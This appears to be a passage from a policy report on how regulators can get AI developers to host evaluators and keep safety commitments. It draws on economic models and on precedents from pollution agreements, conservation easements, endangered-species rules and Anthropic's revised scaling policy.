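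It's hard to say how much additional sharing the act produced. Some companies exchanged warnings before 2015, and the act introduced the liability shield alongside anonymity, secrecy and a new official channel, so a rise in sharing wouldn't show which of them mattered. Congress evidently thought liability deterred companies, but its belief doesn't show how large the effect was.

A comparable law for AI could protect a company from liability for giving evaluators its records in good faith, including when customers claim that it broke a confidentiality clause. The protection shouldn't cover harm that the model causes. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability for a dangerous model by letting evaluators examine it.

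### When rivals carry the same burden

In the gateway example, the company expects to lose $2 million because customers move to rivals with no monitoring. If all its main rivals hosted the same device, this loss (*k*) would fall to about zero. The total cost would then be $10 million, and the company would accept even without a liability shield. A company can therefore rationally refuse to take on a burden alone and still support a rule that imposes it on everyone.

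quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, summarises a mathematical model, written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which AI developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Developers spend less on safety when they are closely matched. Safety can be worst of all when one has a small lead, because the others may take extra risks to catch up. A developer with an overwhelming lead can afford to be more careful.

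In the model, helping the most safety-conscious developer can also backfire. Cheaper compute would let that developer move ahead, and its competitors might respond by cutting their own safety spending. The three think a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than cheaper compute alone, although they had not finished studying that option. These results describe simplified companies, and nobody has checked them against the behaviour of real ones.

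A uniform rule can still favour some competitors. Every owner faced the same daily fee, but the herring boats that stay at sea for two weeks would have owed several times as much per trip as other boats. A requirement to host six evaluators would be a minor expense for Google and a serious one for a developer with 50 employees. This is a reason to scale the requirement to a company's size or the risk of its models.

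### How a threatened law changes the bargain

A government can use the term *qm* to influence companies without spending money, as long as they believe that a law might pass. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models the bargaining between a regulator and a single polluting company. In the model, the company agrees to do more as a mandate becomes more likely, and the amount depends on which side has more bargaining power.

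A simplified version of their reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose a law would require a company to host 400 evaluator-days a year (one evaluator for one day), at a cost to the company of $15,000 each. Under a voluntary agreement the company could arrange the visits around its own work, so each day would cost it only $10,000. This difference reflects the advantage of flexibility that Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) attributes to such agreements. The two sides then reason as follows:

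1. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, a company that refuses to agree faces an expected cost of 0.5 × 400 × $15,000 = $3 million.
2. At $10,000 a day, it does better by agreeing to anything up to 300 days.
3. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect an average of 0.5 × 400 = 200 days, so it rejects any smaller offer.
4. Any number between 200 and 300 leaves both sides better off. A regulator that can make a final offer gets close to 300, while a company that can do so gives little more than 200.

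| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 days | 0 days |
| 20% | 80 days | 120 days |
| 50% | 200 days | 300 days |
| 90% | 360 days | 540 days |

With a 90% chance of legislation, the company might agree to more than the law's 400 days, because flexible days cost it less. With a 50% chance, the company won't agree to as many as 400, but the public gets at least 200 days for certain instead of an even chance of 400 or none.

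The calculation assumes that a voluntary agreement removes the threat. The White House can't promise a cooperative company that Congress or California won't legislate anyway. If a law is likely to pass whatever the company does, refusing makes little difference to the law's chances, so *q* is small and the company has less reason to volunteer. The threat also has to remain believable, and it did not during the two decades when the pipeline regulator left its powers unused.

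An agreement with several companies can survive free-riding. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some companies can still have a reason to take part when the threat is a tax on the whole industry. Suppose six AI developers each face a law that would cost them $50 million, and a joint programme costing $120 million in total would satisfy legislators. If three developers share the cost, each pays $40 million and saves $10 million, while the other three pay nothing. If one of the three then leaves, the remaining two would have to pay $60 million each, which is more than the law would cost them. The programme would collapse and all six would be regulated, so none of the three wants to leave.

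Legislators might accept this outcome for donated compute, but not for model testing, where every developer's participation matters.

### Responsible Care and the missing sanctions

The bargaining model also assumes that companies keep their agreements. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, is a good test of what happens when nobody can punish companies that break them.

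In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association launched an environmental code called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash argues that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

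Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste, without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported the results to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

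In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

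Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they did not improve faster. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is safer to conclude that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress on emissions than that it slowed it.

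The whole industry's emissions fell by almost half over the period, so members could truthfully point to large reductions. But non-members cut emissions faster after 1990 than they had before, while members kept cutting at roughly their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

Joining brought a company the private benefit *b* in the owner's inequality whether or not it made an effort. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which members were trying, and heavy polluters had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar collective-action problems in an Australian study of the programme. An AI pledge that lets companies grade their own compliance would have the same weakness.

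The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The codes covered more than toxic emissions, but King and Lenox didn't examine accidents or the treatment of workers.

### What made other schemes work better

American nuclear power companies had more success with self-regulation. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to oversee, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

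The nuclear case supports combining an industry's expertise with a regulator's power, though it can't show which of the nuclear industry's advantages mattered most. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

By 2002 the chemical industry had made Responsible Care stricter by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He cited a federal report that credited his research with helping to improve Responsible Care, so he isn't a neutral judge of the reforms,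 but his view fits both the chemical and the nuclear evidence.

### Do payments and orders drive out goodwill?

Some people help because they think they should, and a payment can change how they see the request. Economists call this crowding out. The owner's inequality doesn't account for it, because it assumes each dollar of payment adds a dollar of willingness.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about hosting nuclear waste. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents near a proposed site in Switzerland whether they would accept it. Just over half said yes. When the interviewers added that the government would compensate residents every year, only about a quarter agreed, and a larger offer persuaded almost none of the others. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty.

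The effect was large, but the study recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. It also concerned individuals deciding about their own community, whereas a company's directors have to justify an unpaid burden to shareholders, and payment makes that easier. Airlines have kept aircraft in the military reserve for decades in return for government business, so a reward doesn't generally deter companies.

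Crowding out is a greater risk where employees choose to give more than the company requires. An engineer might spend an evening explaining a strange test result to an evaluator because she cares about the answer. If the company started billing the evaluator for her time, she might stop volunteering it. A sensible compromise would be to reimburse the company's expenses without putting a price on each conversation.

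The Swiss study didn't test orders, which could weaken goodwill in another way. If a law requires 400 evaluator-days, managers who would have volunteered 500 may see any beyond 400 as a waste of money. But an order can also help employees who already wanted to cooperate. OpenAI had publicly promised its safety researchers compute, yet they still couldn't get the chips they asked for. A legal duty would have given them a much stronger argument with their managers.

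## How much does it matter whether the obligation is permanent?

The owner's inequality compares gains and costs for a single year, but an owner may have to accept a monitoring device or an evaluator's access rights for decades. Landowners have long faced the choice between 20-year and permanent obligations, and they often behave as if the difference matters, although ordinary discounting suggests it hardly should.

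### The arithmetic of a lasting cost

Companies discount future costs because money they don't pay until later can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, paying $1 at the end of each year for *n* years is equivalent to paying (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ) / 0.08 dollars today.

| Length of obligation | Value today of $1 a year | Share of the permanent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.93 | 7% |
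| 5 years | $3.99 | 32% |
| 20 years | $9.82 | 79% |
| 30 years | $11.26 | 90% |
| For ever | $12.50 | 100% |

In the earlier example with a liability shield, hosting a gateway cost the cloud company $8 million a year. The present value of that cost would be $100 million if the company hosted the gateway forever and $79 million if it hosted it for 20 years. A company that relied on this arithmetic would care a lot whether the obligation lasted one year or 20, but much less whether it ended after 20.

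That changes if the cost grows, as it does when a rule reserves a fixed share of an expanding company's compute. If the cost starts at $1 a year and rises by 5% a year, the present value is $14.36 for a 20-year duty and $33.33 for a permanent one, more than twice as much. If it rises by 8% a year or more, the permanent total has no limit.

### What the right to leave is worth

The table also leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind. Suppose a government offers a cloud company $10 million a year to keep a group of accelerators available for safety tests. After the first year, demand from other customers will settle permanently at either a high or a low level, with equal probability. The company could earn $16 million a year from the same space and power if demand is high, but only $4 million if it is low.

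Under a permanent contract, the company receives $10 million a year regardless of demand. Under a contract it can renew each year, it leaves and earns $16 million if demand is high, and stays and receives $10 million if demand is low. Its average income from the second year on is $13 million, so the right to leave is worth $3 million a year, or about $35 million today. The company would need about $12.8 million a year to prefer the permanent contract. Comparing discounted average payments alone would not show this difference, because other customers would pay $10 million a year on average, the same as the government.

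The right to leave is worth more when demand is harder to predict, and demand for AI chips is very hard to predict. If a company replaces its accelerators every four or five years, a 20-year contract commits it to supplying four or five generations of chips at prices nobody knows yet.

The public loses what the company gains. In this example the company leaves when demand is high, which is probably when developers are training the most new models and evaluators most need the chips.

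### How much more do landowners ask for?

Governments have long paid farmers to protect wetlands and grassland, either for a few years or permanently. Researchers study farmers' preferences with choice experiments, in which farmers pick between hypothetical contracts that differ in length, payment and duties. Schulze, Zagórska and colleagues (2024) reviewed 127 such studies.

Farmers often dislike long commitments. In *Rancher Preferences for Grassland Conservation Reserve Programs*, Kabir, Dennis and colleagues found that ranchers in the northern Great Plains preferred shorter contracts and more flexibility. *Effect of Contract Attribute Levels on Willingness to Participate* found that North Dakota farmers already in a wetland scheme preferred non-binding contracts. Among 209 German farmers, willingness to carry out conservation measures fell markedly if the duty would appear in the land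 register. Danish landowners generally want more than their lost income to plant a forest they can't legally remove, as one would expect if they value being able to change their minds.

Nebraska ranchers are one exception to this pattern. They cared strongly about what a contract would require them to do on their land, but not about its length or the payment, according to *Right Side Up Payment for Ecosystem Services in Privately Owned Grasslands*. All these answers concern hypothetical contracts, so they are better evidence of what farmers dislike than of the exact price they would accept.

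In a US wetland programme, landowners sell the government an easement, a legal right that limits how anyone can use the land, but keep the land itself. Under the terms described by NRCS (2023), the conservation service of the US Department of Agriculture, the government pays the full value of a permanent easement and all the costs of restoring the wetland. For a 30-year easement, it pays 75% of both amounts. By 2025, the programme offered between 75% and 100% of restoration costs for permanent easements (NRCS, 2025).

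Suppose a permanent easement is worth $200,000 and restoration costs $40,000. Under the 2023 terms, an owner who signs permanently receives $200,000 and pays nothing towards restoration. An owner who signs for 30 years receives $150,000 and pays $10,000 towards restoration, and so ends up with $60,000 less.

At a discount rate of 8%, 30 years of lost income are worth 90% of the permanent loss, but the government pays only 75% of the permanent price for a 30-year easement. The permanent easement is therefore the better deal for an owner with that discount rate who has no other plans for the land. The two easements would be equally attractive at a rate of about 4.7%, before counting restoration costs or the value of getting the land back.

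Scenic America's *Scenic Easement Programs by State* listed 16 permanent wetland easements in Alabama in 2022, covering 1,507 acres, and only two 30-year easements, covering 156 acres. One state is a small sample, and officials may have favoured permanent applications. The 75% rate is also a rule that USDA (2007) had already applied in an earlier programme, so it doesn't measure what each owner would accept. Still, many owners evidently will give up an option permanently at the right price, especially on wet land that was never very profitable to farm.

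The timing of payment matters too. Hansen and Hellerstein (2017), in *Which is the lower-cost conservation strategy*, point out that long agreements usually pay owners at the start, while shorter ones pay them every year. If owners discount the future more heavily than the market does, a government can save money by paying upfront. An owner with a personal discount rate of 15% would value $1 a year for 20 years at $6.26, whereas a government that borrows at 4% would have to set aside $13.59 to make the same payments. Upfront payment might help persuade a small cloud company that is short of cash, but the largest companies can borrow cheaply and would gain little.

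Some owners can't promise permanence at any price. The Danish study *Landowners' Willingness to Participate in Temporary and Permanent Agri‐Environmental Schemes* surveyed landowners because they decide on permanent changes in land use. Similarly, a cloud company with ten years left on its lease can't promise to host a device in the building for 20 years unless the landlord agrees. In the United States, permanence can also add to the government's costs, since any permanent physical occupation is a taking under *Loretto*.

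### Cutting trees to avoid a future duty

An owner may accept today's obligation but fear that it will lead to a heavier one. American landowners have destroyed habitat to avoid heavier obligations under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act makes it illegal to harm a protected animal, and the Supreme Court has agreed that this can include damaging its habitat. But an owner may legally clear land that could attract the animal and hasn't yet done so.

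The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in southern pines, usually ones more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines issued in 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine uncut could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners cut their trees early to keep the woodpeckers away, using records of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and accounting for the trees' age, species and value. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut in that period if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171.

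Owners with 171 woodpecker colonies nearby also cut their trees about three years younger on average than owners with seven. Lueck and Michael thought this probably reflected a few owners cutting decades early. One of them, Ben Cone, had to leave 1,500 of his 7,200 acres uncut for the woodpeckers. In response, he cleared potential habitat elsewhere on his property and began harvesting trees at 40 years instead of 80.

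Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in ideal conditions. In the Sandhills region, the estimated loss was 21 to 67 colonies, compared with the 84 that lived on private land there in the early 1980s. But the Endangered Species Act also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael couldn't determine whether the law had saved more habitat than it destroyed.

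Other research supports the finding. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) found that owners near the birds were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that industrial owners reacted to the risk of regulation but other private owners didn't.

AI developers could avoid a future duty in similar ways. A company could keep a model's training just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or stop recording its agents' internal messages because it expected evaluators to demand them. Deleting logs would be worse than cutting trees early, because investigators couldn't recover the logs after an incident.

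### A promise not to ask for more

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began offering Safe Harbor agreements to landowners in the North Carolina Sandhills. The Service sets a baseline by counting the groups of red-cockaded woodpeckers on an owner's land at the start. The owner must maintain the baseline and do any other work in the agreement, but takes on no further restrictions if more birds arrive, according to the Service's *Red-cockaded Woodpecker Safe Harbor Program*. An owner who wants to remove trees used by the additional birds must give 60 days' written notice so that officials can try to move the birds, News From The States reported.

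By 2015, more than 400 owners had enrolled almost 2.5 million acres with 835 woodpecker groups, 160 of them above the baseline, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015). Owners had used their permits to remove only two groups in 20 years. By the time the government reclassified the woodpecker from endangered to threatened in October 2024, 459 owners had joined, the Interior Department said. Their land had 933 active clusters of nest trees, according to the rule published in the Federal Register (2024).

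The agreements' contribution to the bird's recovery is harder to determine. The number of woodpecker groups increased by 25% in the programme's first 20 years, but U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) credited "these and related efforts". Land managers also installed thousands of artificial nest holes and used controlled burning. About 85% of the clusters in the 2024 assessment's mapped populations were on land managed entirely by federal and state agencies. The programme may also have attracted owners who already liked having woodpeckers.

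Some evidence suggests that owners became less inclined to cut early. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) surveyed 530 North Carolina forest owners about 1993 to 1997 and found little sign of early cutting. The government had relaxed its habitat rules by then, and Safe Harbor began midway through the period. But the survey had less information about the trees than the earlier study. It also left out industrial owners, the only group that had reacted to the risk in Michael's 1998 analysis.

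Safe Harbor didn't remove landowners' fear everywhere. After the programme began, the city of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, issued 368 timber-cutting permits in a matter of months, largely because they feared woodpecker rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*.

A promise of no added duties is also worth little if the underlying law is weak. News From The States quoted a warning that a narrower legal definition of "harm" could make the agreements pointless, because owners could then clear habitat without signing one.

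An AI regulator could use the same kind of baseline. Suppose a law required a developer to host four evaluators and the developer voluntarily hosted eight. The regulator could promise not to treat eight as the new minimum and to let the developer return to four after giving notice. Without that promise, a cautious developer would host only four.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Safe Harbor landowners rarely used their freedom to withdraw, but few of them were competing with their neighbours. Anthropic was competing with other AI developers when it withdrew its best-known safety commitment.

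Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped this promise 29 months later, on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

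Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which said that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

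Anthropic had serious reasons for not keeping the promise. If it had paused alone, less careful developers might have overtaken it. It could have kept the promise in name by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The old policy did achieve something, since complying with it led Anthropic to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

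However, a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors continue development and no law restrains them, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in those conditions. It also withdrew before its models reached the higher levels, where keeping the promise would have meant giving up the most. The company in the two-outcome example similarly supplies chips while demand is low and leaves when they become valuable.

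The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also requires a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, an outside review. These measures help outsiders see what the company is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions between April and July 2026, bringing the total to nine in less than three years. A revision can strengthen a policy as easily as weaken it, but a government that relied on the text would have to check it every few months.

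### Terms between temporary and permanent

A government doesn't have to choose between a permanent duty and a promise that a company can drop overnight.

| Term | What it offers the owner | Risk to the public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The duty ends unless lawmakers renew it | An accidental lapse | US chemical-security law, which expired in 2023 |
| Renewable term | Regular chances to leave or renegotiate | Many owners may leave at once | Five-year agreements for earthquake sensors |
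| Notice period | Freedom to leave at any time | Access ends when the notice runs out | 60 days for removing extra woodpecker habitat |
| Cap on added duties | Helping more creates no new obligation | The extra help remains optional | Safe Harbor baseline |
| Fixed binding term | A known end date | No protection afterwards | 30-year wetland easement |

Sunset clauses work badly when the renewal dates are too close together. The Defense Production Act has lapsed twice and been renewed at least 53 times, a failure rate of about 4%. At that rate, a law that needed renewing every year would have roughly a one-in-three chance of lapsing at least once in ten years, compared with about 7% for a law that needed renewing every five years.

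The consequences of a lapse also depend on what replaces the expired rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rule updates for flexHEG, the proposed security processor for AI chips, expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. An access law could similarly let new powers expire after five years but keep a basic duty to report incidents.

A notice period should be long enough to find a replacement or finish the work in progress. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months, so 30 days' notice could end it before the team had reached any conclusions. A company should also have to give its reasons publicly. If Anthropic had given six months' warning before dropping its pause promise, legislators would have had time to consider a law, and competitors would have had time to propose a joint commitment.

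For voluntary agreements, a fixed term with no early exit probably offers the best balance between participation and durability. Suppose 20% of owners would accept a permanent duty, which has a 95% chance of still being in force when an emergency comes. Suppose 90% would make a promise they could withdraw at any time, which has a 15% chance of still being in force. The chance that a given owner is bound in the emergency is then 19% with the permanent duty and about 14% with the revocable promise. If 60% would accept a five-year term with an 80% chance of covering the emergency, the chance is 48%.

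These numbers are invented, but they show why the most durable terms don't always give the most protection when owners can decline. A mandate would reverse the ranking because owners couldn't refuse it.

The end date should fall when a decision is easy for the owner and safe for the public. An agreement to supply accelerators could end when the company replaces that generation of chips. A promise to pause should last at least until the current training run is over and outside evaluators have examined the model, so that a company can't withdraw the promise after seeing a worrying result.
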